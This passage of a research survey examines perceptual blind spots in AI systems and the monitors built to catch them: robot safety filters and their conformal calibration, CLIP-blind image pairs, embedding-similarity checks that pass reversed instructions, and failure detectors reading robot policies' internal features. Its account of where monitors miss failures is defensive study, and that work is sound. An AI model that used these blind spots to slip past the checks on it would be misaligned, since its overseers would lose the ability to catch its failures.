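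On recordings of real robots, the same method failed without the sensor. Models trained to predict force from images alone had an R² below zero, while a model that both received and predicted force reached 0.88. Tan and colleagues also found that a probe could read an object's drag almost perfectly from one model, even though that model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

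In the rice experiment, the robot's ordinary policy proposes movements of the bottle about one second at a time. The world model, trained on 650 trajectories, predicts eight frames for each proposal, and a classifier estimates the probability that rice has spilled in each frame. If the highest probability is below a threshold, the robot carries out the first half of the movement and plans again. Otherwise, it holds still. One version uses only a colour camera, and the other also has a touch sensor in the gripper, which gives evidence of whether the bottle is full.

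Over 50 trials, the colour-only model rated more than half of the actions that caused spills as unlikely to cause them. This is a prediction gap, because the same movement spills rice from a full bottle but not from an empty one.

To compensate, Kim and colleagues chose the threshold by conformal calibration. For each recorded spill, they noted the highest spill probability the model had predicted for the action that caused it. They set the threshold low enough for the filter to catch most of these actions. With 50 recorded spills and a tolerance of 12%, for example, the threshold is the sixth-lowest of the 50 probabilities. If a new spill-causing action comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its probability has a 6 in 51 chance, just under 12%, of falling below the threshold.

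The threshold was 0.24 with touch and 0.02 without it. The colour-only filter therefore has to stop any movement with a predicted spill risk of 2% or more. Since it cannot distinguish full bottles from empty ones, it will also stop many harmless movements. Calibration makes the robot more cautious but adds no information about the bottle. The filter can still accept up to about one in eight of the actions that cause spills.

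### What caution costs and what it misses

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured this drawback in a simulated maze where a ball has to avoid the walls and a randomly placed block. The camera shows the block, but the world model's encoder leaves it out of the embedding. The paper compared a filter that used this embedding with one that used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. It calibrated both to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

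| Measure | World model's embedding | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions accepted, all kinds | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, caused by the block | 15% | 3% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 16% |
| Contrast pairs separated | 0% | 86% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the reachable goals, though many more episodes ended in a collision. Each of the 600 contrast pairs had two scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other.

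The filter on the world model's embedding met its overall target but accepted 15% of the dangers caused by the block. Calibration limits the average acceptance rate over all dangers, and most of the dangers in the maze had nothing to do with the block. The robot can therefore be too cautious in general and not cautious enough in its blind spot. The second encoder could help only because the block was visible in the image, unlike the temperature of the wax.

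How the missing quantity changes over time also matters, and mutual information does not measure this. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that a filter can allow for a hidden quantity with a fixed safety margin if the quantity settles by itself. If the quantity instead grows without limit, never affects the embedding and makes the situation increasingly dangerous, no margin is large enough, and no monitor that reads only the embeddings and actions can detect the danger.

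Their example is a cart that balances a pole, with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it changes. Two runs have exactly the same embeddings, but the cart leaves one end of the track after 1.8 seconds in the first run and the other end after 9 seconds in the second. The world model's prediction errors are the same in both runs, so they give no warning.

### The diagnostic needs a named hazard

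Like any probe, the diagnostic needs labels, so it can measure a suspected blind spot but cannot reveal one that nobody suspects. For the wax, the researchers had to suspect that heat was the problem, attach an infrared camera, choose a limit of 72°C and use it to label every moment. If the wax also gave off harmful fumes and nobody had labelled them, the colour camera's score would still be 0.221.

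Conformal calibration has the same limit, because it needs recorded failures of a known kind. Training with an extra sensor requires a little less advance knowledge of the failure. The decoder reconstructs the whole infrared image, not just the label for overheated wax, so the embedding may also come to represent a hot pan handle that nobody has labelled as a hazard. But the filter will protect a person from the handle only if its failure classifier has learned that touching it is unsafe, which again requires a label. Somebody must also have suspected heat to choose an infrared camera, since a gas sensor would have been the right choice for the fumes.

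## Pretrained encoders that give different images or sentences nearly the same embedding

Kim and colleagues trained the wax robot's encoder on recordings of its own task. Many agents instead use a pretrained encoder, which another organisation has trained on a large collection of images or texts. Developers often leave this encoder frozen and train only the layers that turn its embeddings into actions. This saves data and computing time, but the agent will have trouble telling apart any inputs to which the encoder gives nearly the same embedding. If a popular image encoder does this with left-pointing and right-pointing arrows, every agent that relies on its embeddings will have trouble distinguishing them.

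Pretrained encoders differ in which images or sentences they merge by giving them nearly the same embedding, so developers can compare two encoders to find merges that nobody suspected, without labels or a list of features.

### Searching with two encoders

CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining) learns from images and their captions. Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. Details that captions seldom mention, such as the direction a dog is facing, therefore have little effect on the training objective. DINOv2 learns from images alone. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) explains that DINOv2 is trained to produce matching embeddings for cropped, flipped, blurred and recoloured copies of the same image.

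Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for images on which the two encoders disagree:

1. They computed CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings for images from two large public collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics.
2. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so these limits correspond to less than 18 degrees in CLIP and more than 53 degrees in DINOv2.
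3. They looked at the pairs, named the visible difference and wrote simple questions about it, such as whether the dog is facing left or right.

The result was 150 "CLIP-blind pairs" with 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing scores 25%. A model that treats the two images as identical gives the same answer for both, so it gets half of the questions right but scores 0% on pairs.

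People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so they got at least 91% of the pairs right. Among the vision-language models of the time (language models that also accept images), only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, and GPT-4V scored more than 50 points below people.

GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine patterns. Tong and colleagues then tested ten CLIP-type encoders, the largest with five billion parameters, on 15 pairs per pattern. Each encoder had to match two images to two captions.

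| Pattern | Original CLIP, pairs correct out of 15 | Best of the ten encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 2 | 4 |
| Presence of specific features | 2 | 4 |
| State and condition | 3 | 11 |
| Quantity and count | 3 | 6 |
| Position and relations | 2 | 5 |
| Colour and appearance | 8 | 10 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 3 | 7 |
| Text in the image | 1 | 4 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 2 | 8 |

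Guessing would get just under four pairs right in each row. Tong and colleagues concluded that larger encoders and more training data had helped only with colour and with state. The results in the other rows are less certain than this conclusion suggests, because one pair changes a score by almost 7 percentage points. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting individual rows for this reason. The original CLIP was also bound to do badly, because the search had selected pairs with similar CLIP embeddings.

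### Where current models stand

Current models do much better on simple visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models, which include GPT-6.2 Astra and two versions of Gemini 4, answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The people who checked the original questions without tools got 90.8% right.

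The models score lower when they have to answer correctly every time. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a stricter score gives the chance that a model answers every variant correctly four times in a row. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this score. People answered each question once, so they have no comparable score.

Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, although only 58% of the questions included an image. The largest groups were errors about a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounted objects (23%), which resemble several of the 2024 patterns. These shares are approximate because another AI model assigned the causes. More reasoning also helped less with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 98% in mathematics and symbol tasks, but only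 from 67% to 70% in vision.

These results do not show that encoders merged the images. About half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, which are the most likely cases of merging. The other half came from questions that the model sometimes answered correctly, so at least some of the necessary information was probably available.

A harder test shows how a model can score low even when its encoder hasn't merged the images. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu et al., 2026) showed models four views of a room, one of them rendered after an object had moved, turned or disappeared. GPT-6 Astra Pro identified the odd view in 39.7% of cases and people in 83.3%. For turned objects, the model scored 7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. When a smaller development study replaced one confusing view with a clear frontal one, Astra Pro found every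 missing or swapped object. It could evidently register those changes, and its difficulty was in combining several viewpoints.

### Close embeddings can still contain the difference

CLIP produces one summary vector for the whole image and several hundred others, called patch tokens, that describe small parts of it. CLIP compares images with captions using only the summary vector, but a vision-language model built on CLIP usually takes the patch tokens as input.

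In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) tested CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 on photographs of the same two objects in different arrangements, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. CLIP matched 49% of the individual images to the right caption but matched both images correctly in only 1.9% of the pairs, as one would expect if it treated both arrangements alike. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses the same frozen CLIP encoder, got 93.2% of the pairs right.

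To find out why, the researchers retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary vector as input. It scored 8.7% on the left-right pairs, while a version that had the same kind of training but kept the patch tokens scored 68.9%. A language model can therefore get the left-right distinction from the patch tokens, but apparently not from the summary vector.

Even a linear probe can recover some other distinctions that caption matching misses. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that linear probes on CLIP's image embeddings could detect which colour belonged to which shape. High cosine similarity between two embeddings is therefore a reason to suspect that the encoder has merged the inputs, but not proof. Developers should run the search on the vectors that their agent's policy takes as input, then test the suspicious pairs with a probe as capable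 as the policy.

Models can also give wrong answers about visual details they can describe correctly. For *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024), Zhao, Yuan and colleagues wrote questions about images with similar CLIP embeddings. GPT-4o answered 60% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but described the same details correctly 84% of the time. The right answer was always "no", so a tendency to answer "yes" could explain part of the gap.

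### What the second encoder misses

The search misses image pairs that have nearly the same embedding in both CLIP and DINOv2. Mirror images may be one example. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) found that flipping an image horizontally hardly changes its CLIP embedding, and DINOv2 is trained to ignore flips. Both encoders could therefore place a left-turn sign close to its mirror image. The search did find dogs facing opposite ways, but these were separate photographs, and other differences between them may explain why their DINOv2 embeddings were far apart.

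DINOv2's final embedding is also likely to miss differences in written text. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* reports that the model's final layers lose text-related information that its earlier layers retain. The final embedding might therefore not separate a white van from an ambulance if they differed only in their lettering. An earlier layer would be a better reference in this case, as would the newer DINOv3, whose final layers keep such information.

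Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the errors of 24 models on visual tasks. On tasks where at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. Kelly and colleagues describe one spatial question that 15 of 18 models got wrong at least once. The models failed 78 of 108 tries at it but only 11 tries at its three variants combined. Adding a third encoder may therefore help less than hoped. Adding more image encoders also wouldn't reveal the temperature of the wax, since they all start from the same pixels.

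The search also finds many differences that don't matter. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on the same images with the same architecture. CLIP responded more to object categories and text, while DINO responded more to colours and styles. Many image pairs that only DINO separates will therefore differ in ways that most agents can ignore. Tong and colleagues left the question writers to judge which differences mattered, and did not ask whether two images called for different actions.

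Groups of images may be easier to judge than single pairs. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one shared dictionary of visual concepts for several encoders and looks for concepts that only one of them uses. The concepts specific to DINOv2 included depth, perspective and the corners of solid objects. An overseer who knows that an agent's encoder does not represent depth can think of dangerous cases that are not in the image collection.

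### Negation, numbers and word order

Text encoders turn a sentence or a page into a single embedding. Agent software compares these embeddings to search notes, remove duplicates, or check that a rewritten instruction means the same as the original.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check of the last kind from a working agent system. The check raises an alarm if the similarity between the old and new instructions falls below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, because all of them scored at least 0.83. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", for example, gave a similarity of 0.96. The similarity score was least useful for detecting changes from "must" to "should" and changes in quantities.

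Changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. A similarity score that mostly reflects wording will therefore be higher for the reversal than for the paraphrase. To separate wording from meaning, Frias wrote four versions of each of 20 sentences. Two versions agreed with the original and two contradicted it, and in each pair, one was worded similarly to the original and the other differently.

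Frias measured the probability that an agreeing version scores higher than a contradicting one, where guessing gives 0.5. When similarly worded contradictions were compared with differently worded agreements, this probability was at most 0.04 for every encoder. When the wording overlapped equally, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling complete reversals from paraphrases with the same overlap. The study is small and has a single author, but it suggests that some encoders retain much of the distinction between agreement and contradiction, which a fixed similarity threshold fails to use.

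Other work on negation supports this. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a phrase moves its embedding in a vision-language model by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. The embedding therefore contains information about the negation, but comparing it with an image's embedding makes poor use of that information. It may be harder to recover what the negation applies to. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested encoders that match descriptions to sounds. One encoder gave a similarity of 0.90 to two descriptions that mentioned the same sounds but negated different ones. A search for rain without barking could therefore return a recording of barking without rain.

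Text encoders also have trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 text encoders on 1,000 questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?" came with one answer about a 20% stake and one about a 5% stake. On average, the correct answer's embedding was more similar to the question's 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was highest, at 62%, for numbers such as 0.8, and no better than chance for four-digit integers. An encoder could give the two answers quite different embeddings and still fail this test, because the correct answer's embedding must also be the one more similar to the question's.

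Changing the order of the words in a sentence can change who does what to whom. In one test used by Li, Koh and Du, a model has to match two captions that contain the same words in a different order to their images. CLIP got 27.8% of the pairs right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while LLaVA-1.5 got 39.8%.

### Text that the agent never receives

An encoder with a length limit gives two texts the same embedding if they differ only after that limit. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared 22,000 image captions, averaging 150 words, with altered versions. In 43% of the pairs, the alteration came after CLIP's limit, so both versions received the same score. This can happen even if the language model is injective, because injectivity applies only to the text the model reads. An agent that represents web pages with such an encoder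 would miss a warning at the bottom of a long page.

Software that selects text for an agent can have the same effect. Frias tested a filter from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, that removes a document as redundant if its similarity to another exceeds 0.95. When two documents contradicted each other, the filter removed one in 20% to 90% of cases, depending on the encoder. If one note contains an instruction to withhold a drug and another an instruction to administer it, the agent may receive only one note and have no sign of a conflict. Summarizing text carries a similar risk, because a careless summary might omit a condition from an instruction. Some of the 56 rewrites had such an omission, and they also passed the check. But Frias tested these components separately and did not measure what an agent did with the remaining text.

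### From wrong answers to wrong actions

Most of this evidence comes from models answering questions rather than acting. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested six general-purpose models on both perception and control. In the control task, a simulated robot had to navigate to an object in a home using only its camera images. GPT-6 Astra reached the target in 78% of episodes, and the others in 48% to 70%.

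GPT-6 Astra also scored highest on spatial reasoning about flat images, at 96%, about the same as people. Among the other models, better perception did not reliably lead to better control. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 in spatial reasoning (87% against 79%) but reached fewer targets (48% against 64%). Navigation also requires planning and memory, so these totals don't measure how many failures began with a merge.

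The maze with the movable block gives more direct evidence because only the safety filter's encoder changed. Researchers could test pretrained encoders in a similar way by training one robot policy on CLIP's summary vector and another on its patch tokens, then comparing them on a task where left and right require different movements. Li, Koh and Du made this comparison with questions instead of a robot task, and the choice of vectors determined whether the model could tell left from right.

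### Repairing a pretrained encoder

Giving the policy the patch tokens may be enough if they contain the distinction. Otherwise, developers can add a second encoder. Tong and colleagues blended DINOv2's features into LLaVA and found that a larger share of DINOv2 improved answers about visual details but made the model worse at following instructions. Keeping both sets of features and interleaving them improved the visual answers without this drawback.

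Changing CLIP itself has had mixed results. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) aligned CLIP's embeddings more closely with DINOv2's, but scores on the CLIP-blind pairs rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points. For one encoder, the number of correct pairs rose from 17 to 21 out of 135. Li, Koh and Du tried to teach CLIP left and right by adding captions with the two words swapped. In their main experiment, which kept the image encoder frozen, the score on left-right pairs fell from 1.9% to 1.0%. Unfreezing the image encoder of a related model, SigLIP, did not help either.

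*Grid2Matrix* (2026) mapped the areas of an image where vision-language models misread a grid of coloured cells. Further training the pretrained encoder together with a language model improved overall accuracy, but many of the encoder's original weak areas remained.

Fine-tuning on the exact distinction worked better in the test with four views of a room. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, on 700 of their questions and tested it on new rooms. Its accuracy rose from 22% to 33% with training on the answers alone, and to 42% when the training also included written explanations. Someone has to identify the distinction before a model can be fine-tuned on it, and the search with a second encoder is meant to do that.

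A repair can also work on the developers' own examples and fail elsewhere. For text, Frias tried a rule that used both similarity and word overlap. Its balanced accuracy was 75% on the first set of rewrites but 53%, close to chance, on a set written separately. The relationship between wording and meaning differed between the two sets.

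## Robot policies examined from the inside

Many robots now use pretrained encoders like these. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model that developers have trained further on recordings of robots, so that it can turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most VLAs output a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, takes new images and computes the next chunk.

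VLAs are unreliable outside the tasks they were trained on, so researchers have built detectors that monitor a VLA and raise an alarm when a task is going wrong. Several of these detectors take the network's internal vectors as input, which is also where a merge would occur. However, a failure does not always come from a blind spot. A robot may drop a slippery cup even when its embedding represents the cup well.

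### A failure score from the last layer

*SAFE* (2025) puts the success rates of VLAs at 80% to 90% on familiar tasks and 30% to 60% on new ones. Nobody can collect failures for every new task in advance, so the paper proposes a single failure detector, SAFE, that should also work on tasks it has never seen.

The researchers ran VLAs on a range of tasks and labelled each run as a success or a failure, without marking when the failed runs went wrong. At every step, SAFE reads the vectors in the VLA's last layer, just before the VLA turns them into movements, and outputs a failure score. One version, SAFE-MLP, uses a small network to give each step a value between 0 and 1, then adds up the values over the run. Another, SAFE-LSTM, uses a small network with a memory.

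The design came from a plot of the internal features of one VLA, π0-FAST, on ten long tasks in the LIBERO simulator. Features from failing runs gathered in the same region, which the researchers call the "failure zone", even when the tasks had different objects and instructions. In one run, the robot worked normally until it dropped a pot, and then its features moved into the zone. The plot reduces high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions, which can exaggerate clusters, so the detection results are better evidence.

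The table gives these results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column gives results for a simpler method that checks whether a vector is closer to stored vectors from failures or from successes.

| Policy and simulator | SAFE-MLP, familiar tasks | SAFE-MLP, unseen tasks | Nearest stored vectors, unseen tasks |
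|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

SAFE-MLP loses little accuracy on unseen tasks, which supports the idea that failures from different tasks have something in common. Its average lead over the simpler method comes mostly from SimplerEnv, where each split holds out only one task per robot. SAFE-MLP also did best in tests on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, where its alarms came after the policy had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper.

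In one simulated run, OpenVLA missed its grasp but went on to the placing movement with an empty gripper, and SAFE raised an alarm. OpenVLA's last layer must therefore have contained some sign of the problem that the policy did not act on. In such a case, the policy needs retraining and the encoder may be fine. SAFE can find such problems because failing and successful runs have different embeddings.

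### Setting the alarm with conformal prediction

A failure score needs a threshold. Conformal prediction sets one from recorded runs, without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution.

Suppose a robot has completed 99 successful runs and its owner accepts false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The owner records the highest failure score from each run and sets the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these 99 scores. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

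SAFE uses a version in which the threshold changes during the run. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful runs plus a margin. The margin is wide enough that a new successful run should stay below the threshold from start to finish with the chosen probability.

SAFE's guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. The rice-pouring robot's filter applied the same calculation to recorded spills, so it limited missed spills but not needless stops. SAFE's guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, but the researchers calibrated the detector on familiar tasks and then tested it on unseen ones. The guarantee therefore does not strictly hold for unseen tasks, where the detector would be most useful.

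### Splitting activity into named features

SAFE outputs a single number, so it does not show why it raised an alarm. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) proposes MIND, which also aims to identify what went wrong inside the policy.

MIND works on activations, the vectors that a layer of the network outputs. A single coordinate of an activation rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more quantities than the layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second network that approximates an activation x by a weighted sum of fixed directions:

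x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ.

Here, b is a constant vector, each u is a direction and each α is a weight of zero or more. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ).

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second pushes most weights to zero, so that only a few directions are active at a time. Each direction is a sparse feature, and its weight is the feature's strength. Training needs no labels. For OpenVLA, the activations have 4,096 coordinates and the autoencoder has 16,384 sparse features, of which around 50 are active at once. On one group of tasks, the sum did not account for about a fifth of the variation in the activations, and anything in that fifth is unavailable to MIND.

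Ahmed and colleagues wrote a list of concepts before examining any features. Some describe the present state, such as "bowl grasped", and others the next action, such as "gripper closing next". In simulated tasks, the simulator recorded when each concept was true. To name a feature after a concept, they required that the concept be true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, and that the feature be active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept was true. The feature then had to pass the same test on new episodes. For OpenVLA, these included new starting positions and a task that was new to MIND.

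In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the premise of superposition and argues that people can understand most neurons in modern networks directly. Ahmed and colleagues' test gives some evidence against this for robot policies, because none of OpenVLA's individual neurons could be named under the same rule.

Suppose the robot must put a black bowl on a plate, but its gripper closes short of the bowl. An observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If the "gripper closing next" feature is active and the "gripper near bowl" feature is not, MIND classifies the failure as a premature decision. If both features were active while the gripper was short of the bowl, that would point to a misjudged position.

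The misjudged position is closer to a blind spot, because the policy represents the gripper as being at the bowl when it is still short of it. But both features are also active in a successful grasp, so MIND's record looks normal until the gripper has closed on air and the "bowl grasped" feature stays inactive.

An inactive feature is also weak evidence that the policy does not represent a concept. A feature can be named "gripper near bowl" even if it is inactive in 95% of the cases where the gripper is near the bowl. For a real robot placing a pot and a lid, Ahmed and colleagues found named features in one part of the network for only three kinds of next action, yet a linear probe on the same activations could predict the next action almost perfectly. When no named feature for a concept becomes active, MIND's written diagnosis reports that the policy did not represent the concept, which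 may be wrong.

### Does the policy act through these features?

A feature may correlate with an action without affecting it. To test for an effect, Ahmed and colleagues clamped features, holding a feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while the robot worked in simulation.

For 12 of 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA, clamping a single feature raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features to the same multiple had little effect. The two exceptions were both features for moving down. Clamping them raised the share from about 35% to 68% in one group of tasks and to 54% in another.

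In another VLA, π0.5, clamping moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Clamping a feature that was active before movements in the positive x direction reduced the share of those movements from 36% to 6%. Directions that the researchers had fitted to labelled actions also moved the arm the wrong way, so the naming rule did not cause the reversal. Evidently, strengthening a direction that predicts an action can make that action less likely.

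These tests covered features for actions but not features for states. The bowl diagnosis depends on the policy using "gripper near bowl" when it chooses to close the gripper, and the tests did not check whether it does.

### How well the named features detect failures

For each named feature, MIND records whether the feature is active, how often it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it has switched on and off. A linear model combines these numbers into a failure score. The table compares MIND with a monitor that reads the full activations and uses the same labels. The percentages are the share of successful runs that had a false alarm.

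| Policy and task | Named features: AUROC | Full activations: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
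| π0.5 on a real robot, pot and lid | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
| π0.5 on a real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

The two AUROC values for π0.5 in simulation are too close to separate, but the monitor using named features halved the false alarms and caught 99% of failures, compared with 95% for the other monitor. It also raised the alarm sooner, a median of 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. On the real robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to short recordings, because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong.

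The explanations are less accurate than the alarms. A language model turns MIND's record into a short diagnosis, which gave the right type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A simple mechanical rule that used the same record did about as well. The researchers blame the list of concepts, which covers too few stages of the tasks to separate the types of failure.

### General or memorised features

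In an earlier study, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA. They found that most features were memorised, meaning they responded to one training episode or a few similar scenes, which casts doubt on how much sparse features reveal.

Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand as general or memorised, and trained a classifier on four statistics, including the share of episodes in which a feature is active and how long it stays active. The classifier labelled 97% of features as memorised in the main part of π0.5 after training on the LIBERO tasks, and 99.6% in OpenVLA. The figure was 89% for a π0.5 trained on DROID, a more varied dataset with 1,545 tasks, compared with 130 in LIBERO.

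The researchers could still control the robot through the general features. One became active when the gripper was lined up above an object, and strengthening it made the robot hover over the object without picking it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying objects made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.

Ahmed and colleagues reply that the high share of memorised features results from the method. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a frame before training the autoencoder, which could blur a quantity that only a few tokens represent. They also relied on a person to interpret each feature and did not test the interpretation on new episodes. MIND trains on each token separately and finds many features whose names still fit on new episodes.

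This shows that general features exist, but not that they are the majority. In the main part of π0.5 on the real robot, at most about 230 of 8,192 features (less than 3%) were given a name in either task. The rest are not necessarily memorised, since some may represent things missing from the list. The percentages are also rough, because Swann and colleagues trained the classifier on few examples and left out ambiguous features. They recommend comparing the shares between models instead of relying on the absolute numbers.

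Memorisation can cause blind spots because a policy that has memorised a scene may repeat the same movements after an object has moved. Swann and colleagues cite tests in which the success rates of VLAs fell from above 90% to almost zero when researchers systematically changed the tasks. Instructions can also have too little influence on a policy. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang studied three robot policies over more than 25,000 episodes and found that vision dominates their behaviour. If a policy responds to a kitchen scene in the same way whatever the instruction, it is in effect treating different tasks as the same task.

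### Detectors that use distance or actions

SAFE and MIND both learn from recorded failures. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid this with a detector that combines two signals. One is a novelty score, which measures how far the VLA's last-layer vector f lies from those in its training data:

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

μ is the average training vector and Σ describes how the training vectors vary. This squared Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training vectors vary little. The other signal compares two consecutive action chunks where they overlap in time. A large disagreement means that the policy keeps changing its plan. The alarm sounds if either signal exceeds its threshold.

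Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the LIBERO tasks in many ways. They measured accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect. They measured delay as a fraction of the run and counted a missed failure as a delay of the whole run.

| Signal | X-VLA: accuracy | X-VLA: delay | π0.5: accuracy | π0.5: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal distance | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
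| Action disagreement | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

For X-VLA, adding the internal distance made the alarms earlier but slightly less accurate. For π0.5, it improved neither their timing nor their accuracy. On the real-world tasks, each signal was better on some tasks.

The detector in *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the disagreement between chunks and the overall size of the movements in the current chunk, but no internal vectors. A small network trained on successful and failed runs combines these two measures with the elapsed time and the written task description.

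Huang and colleagues measured AUROC using only the first quarter of each run. ActProbe averaged 0.77 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on unseen ones, while SAFE-MLP averaged 0.76 and 0.65. The researchers suggest that internal features mix a scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a detector trained on those features partly learns what the training scenes looked like.

ActProbe did worse on a real humanoid robot after training only in simulation with a different robot. It was correct in 11 of 24 trials and SAFE-MLP in 5, while coin tosses would be correct in 12 on average.

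Even if actions are often enough to detect a failure, internal features can give an earlier warning, as with X-VLA, and can help when a failing robot moves smoothly. Seligmann and colleagues found that internal distance worked better when a robot kept retrying the same movement or fell back on a default one. *FailureSpot* (2026) also describes runs in which consecutive action chunks stay very similar while the robot keeps failing. Internal features can also help show whether the encoder or the policy is at fault.

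### Why a merged state looks normal

Suppose a robot clears cups from a table, and its encoder gives an empty cup and a cup full of hot tea the same embedding. The robot tips every cup it lifts, which is harmless for the empty cups but spills the tea.

VLA-FAIL gives the full cup a low novelty score because the cup's embedding matches those of the many empty cups in the training data. The policy also computes the same movements for both cups, so consecutive action chunks are consistent and normal in size. Any detector that uses only the embedding and the resulting actions must give both cups the same score until the tea spills. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss failures in which both the features and the actions are consistent, such as when a robot confidently ignores an instruction.

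*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead makes small changes to the VLA's parameters and measures how much its actions vary. This method has the same weakness if the altered copies still merge the two cups, because every copy then treats them alike.

Conformal prediction makes the problem worse. Suppose the calibration runs all involve empty cups, and the owner allows false alarms in 5% of them. The embedding doesn't distinguish full cups from empty ones before the spill, so even a better detector of the same kind would warn in time for at most about 5% of the full cups. If empty cups make up only a quarter of the successful runs, all the false alarms could fall on them, and the limit would rise to 20%.

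After the spill, the camera may show a wet table, and the embedding may then move into SAFE's failure zone. Detecting the failure at that point would help a robot that can retry a grasp, but it would be too late to protect anyone whose hand was under the cup.

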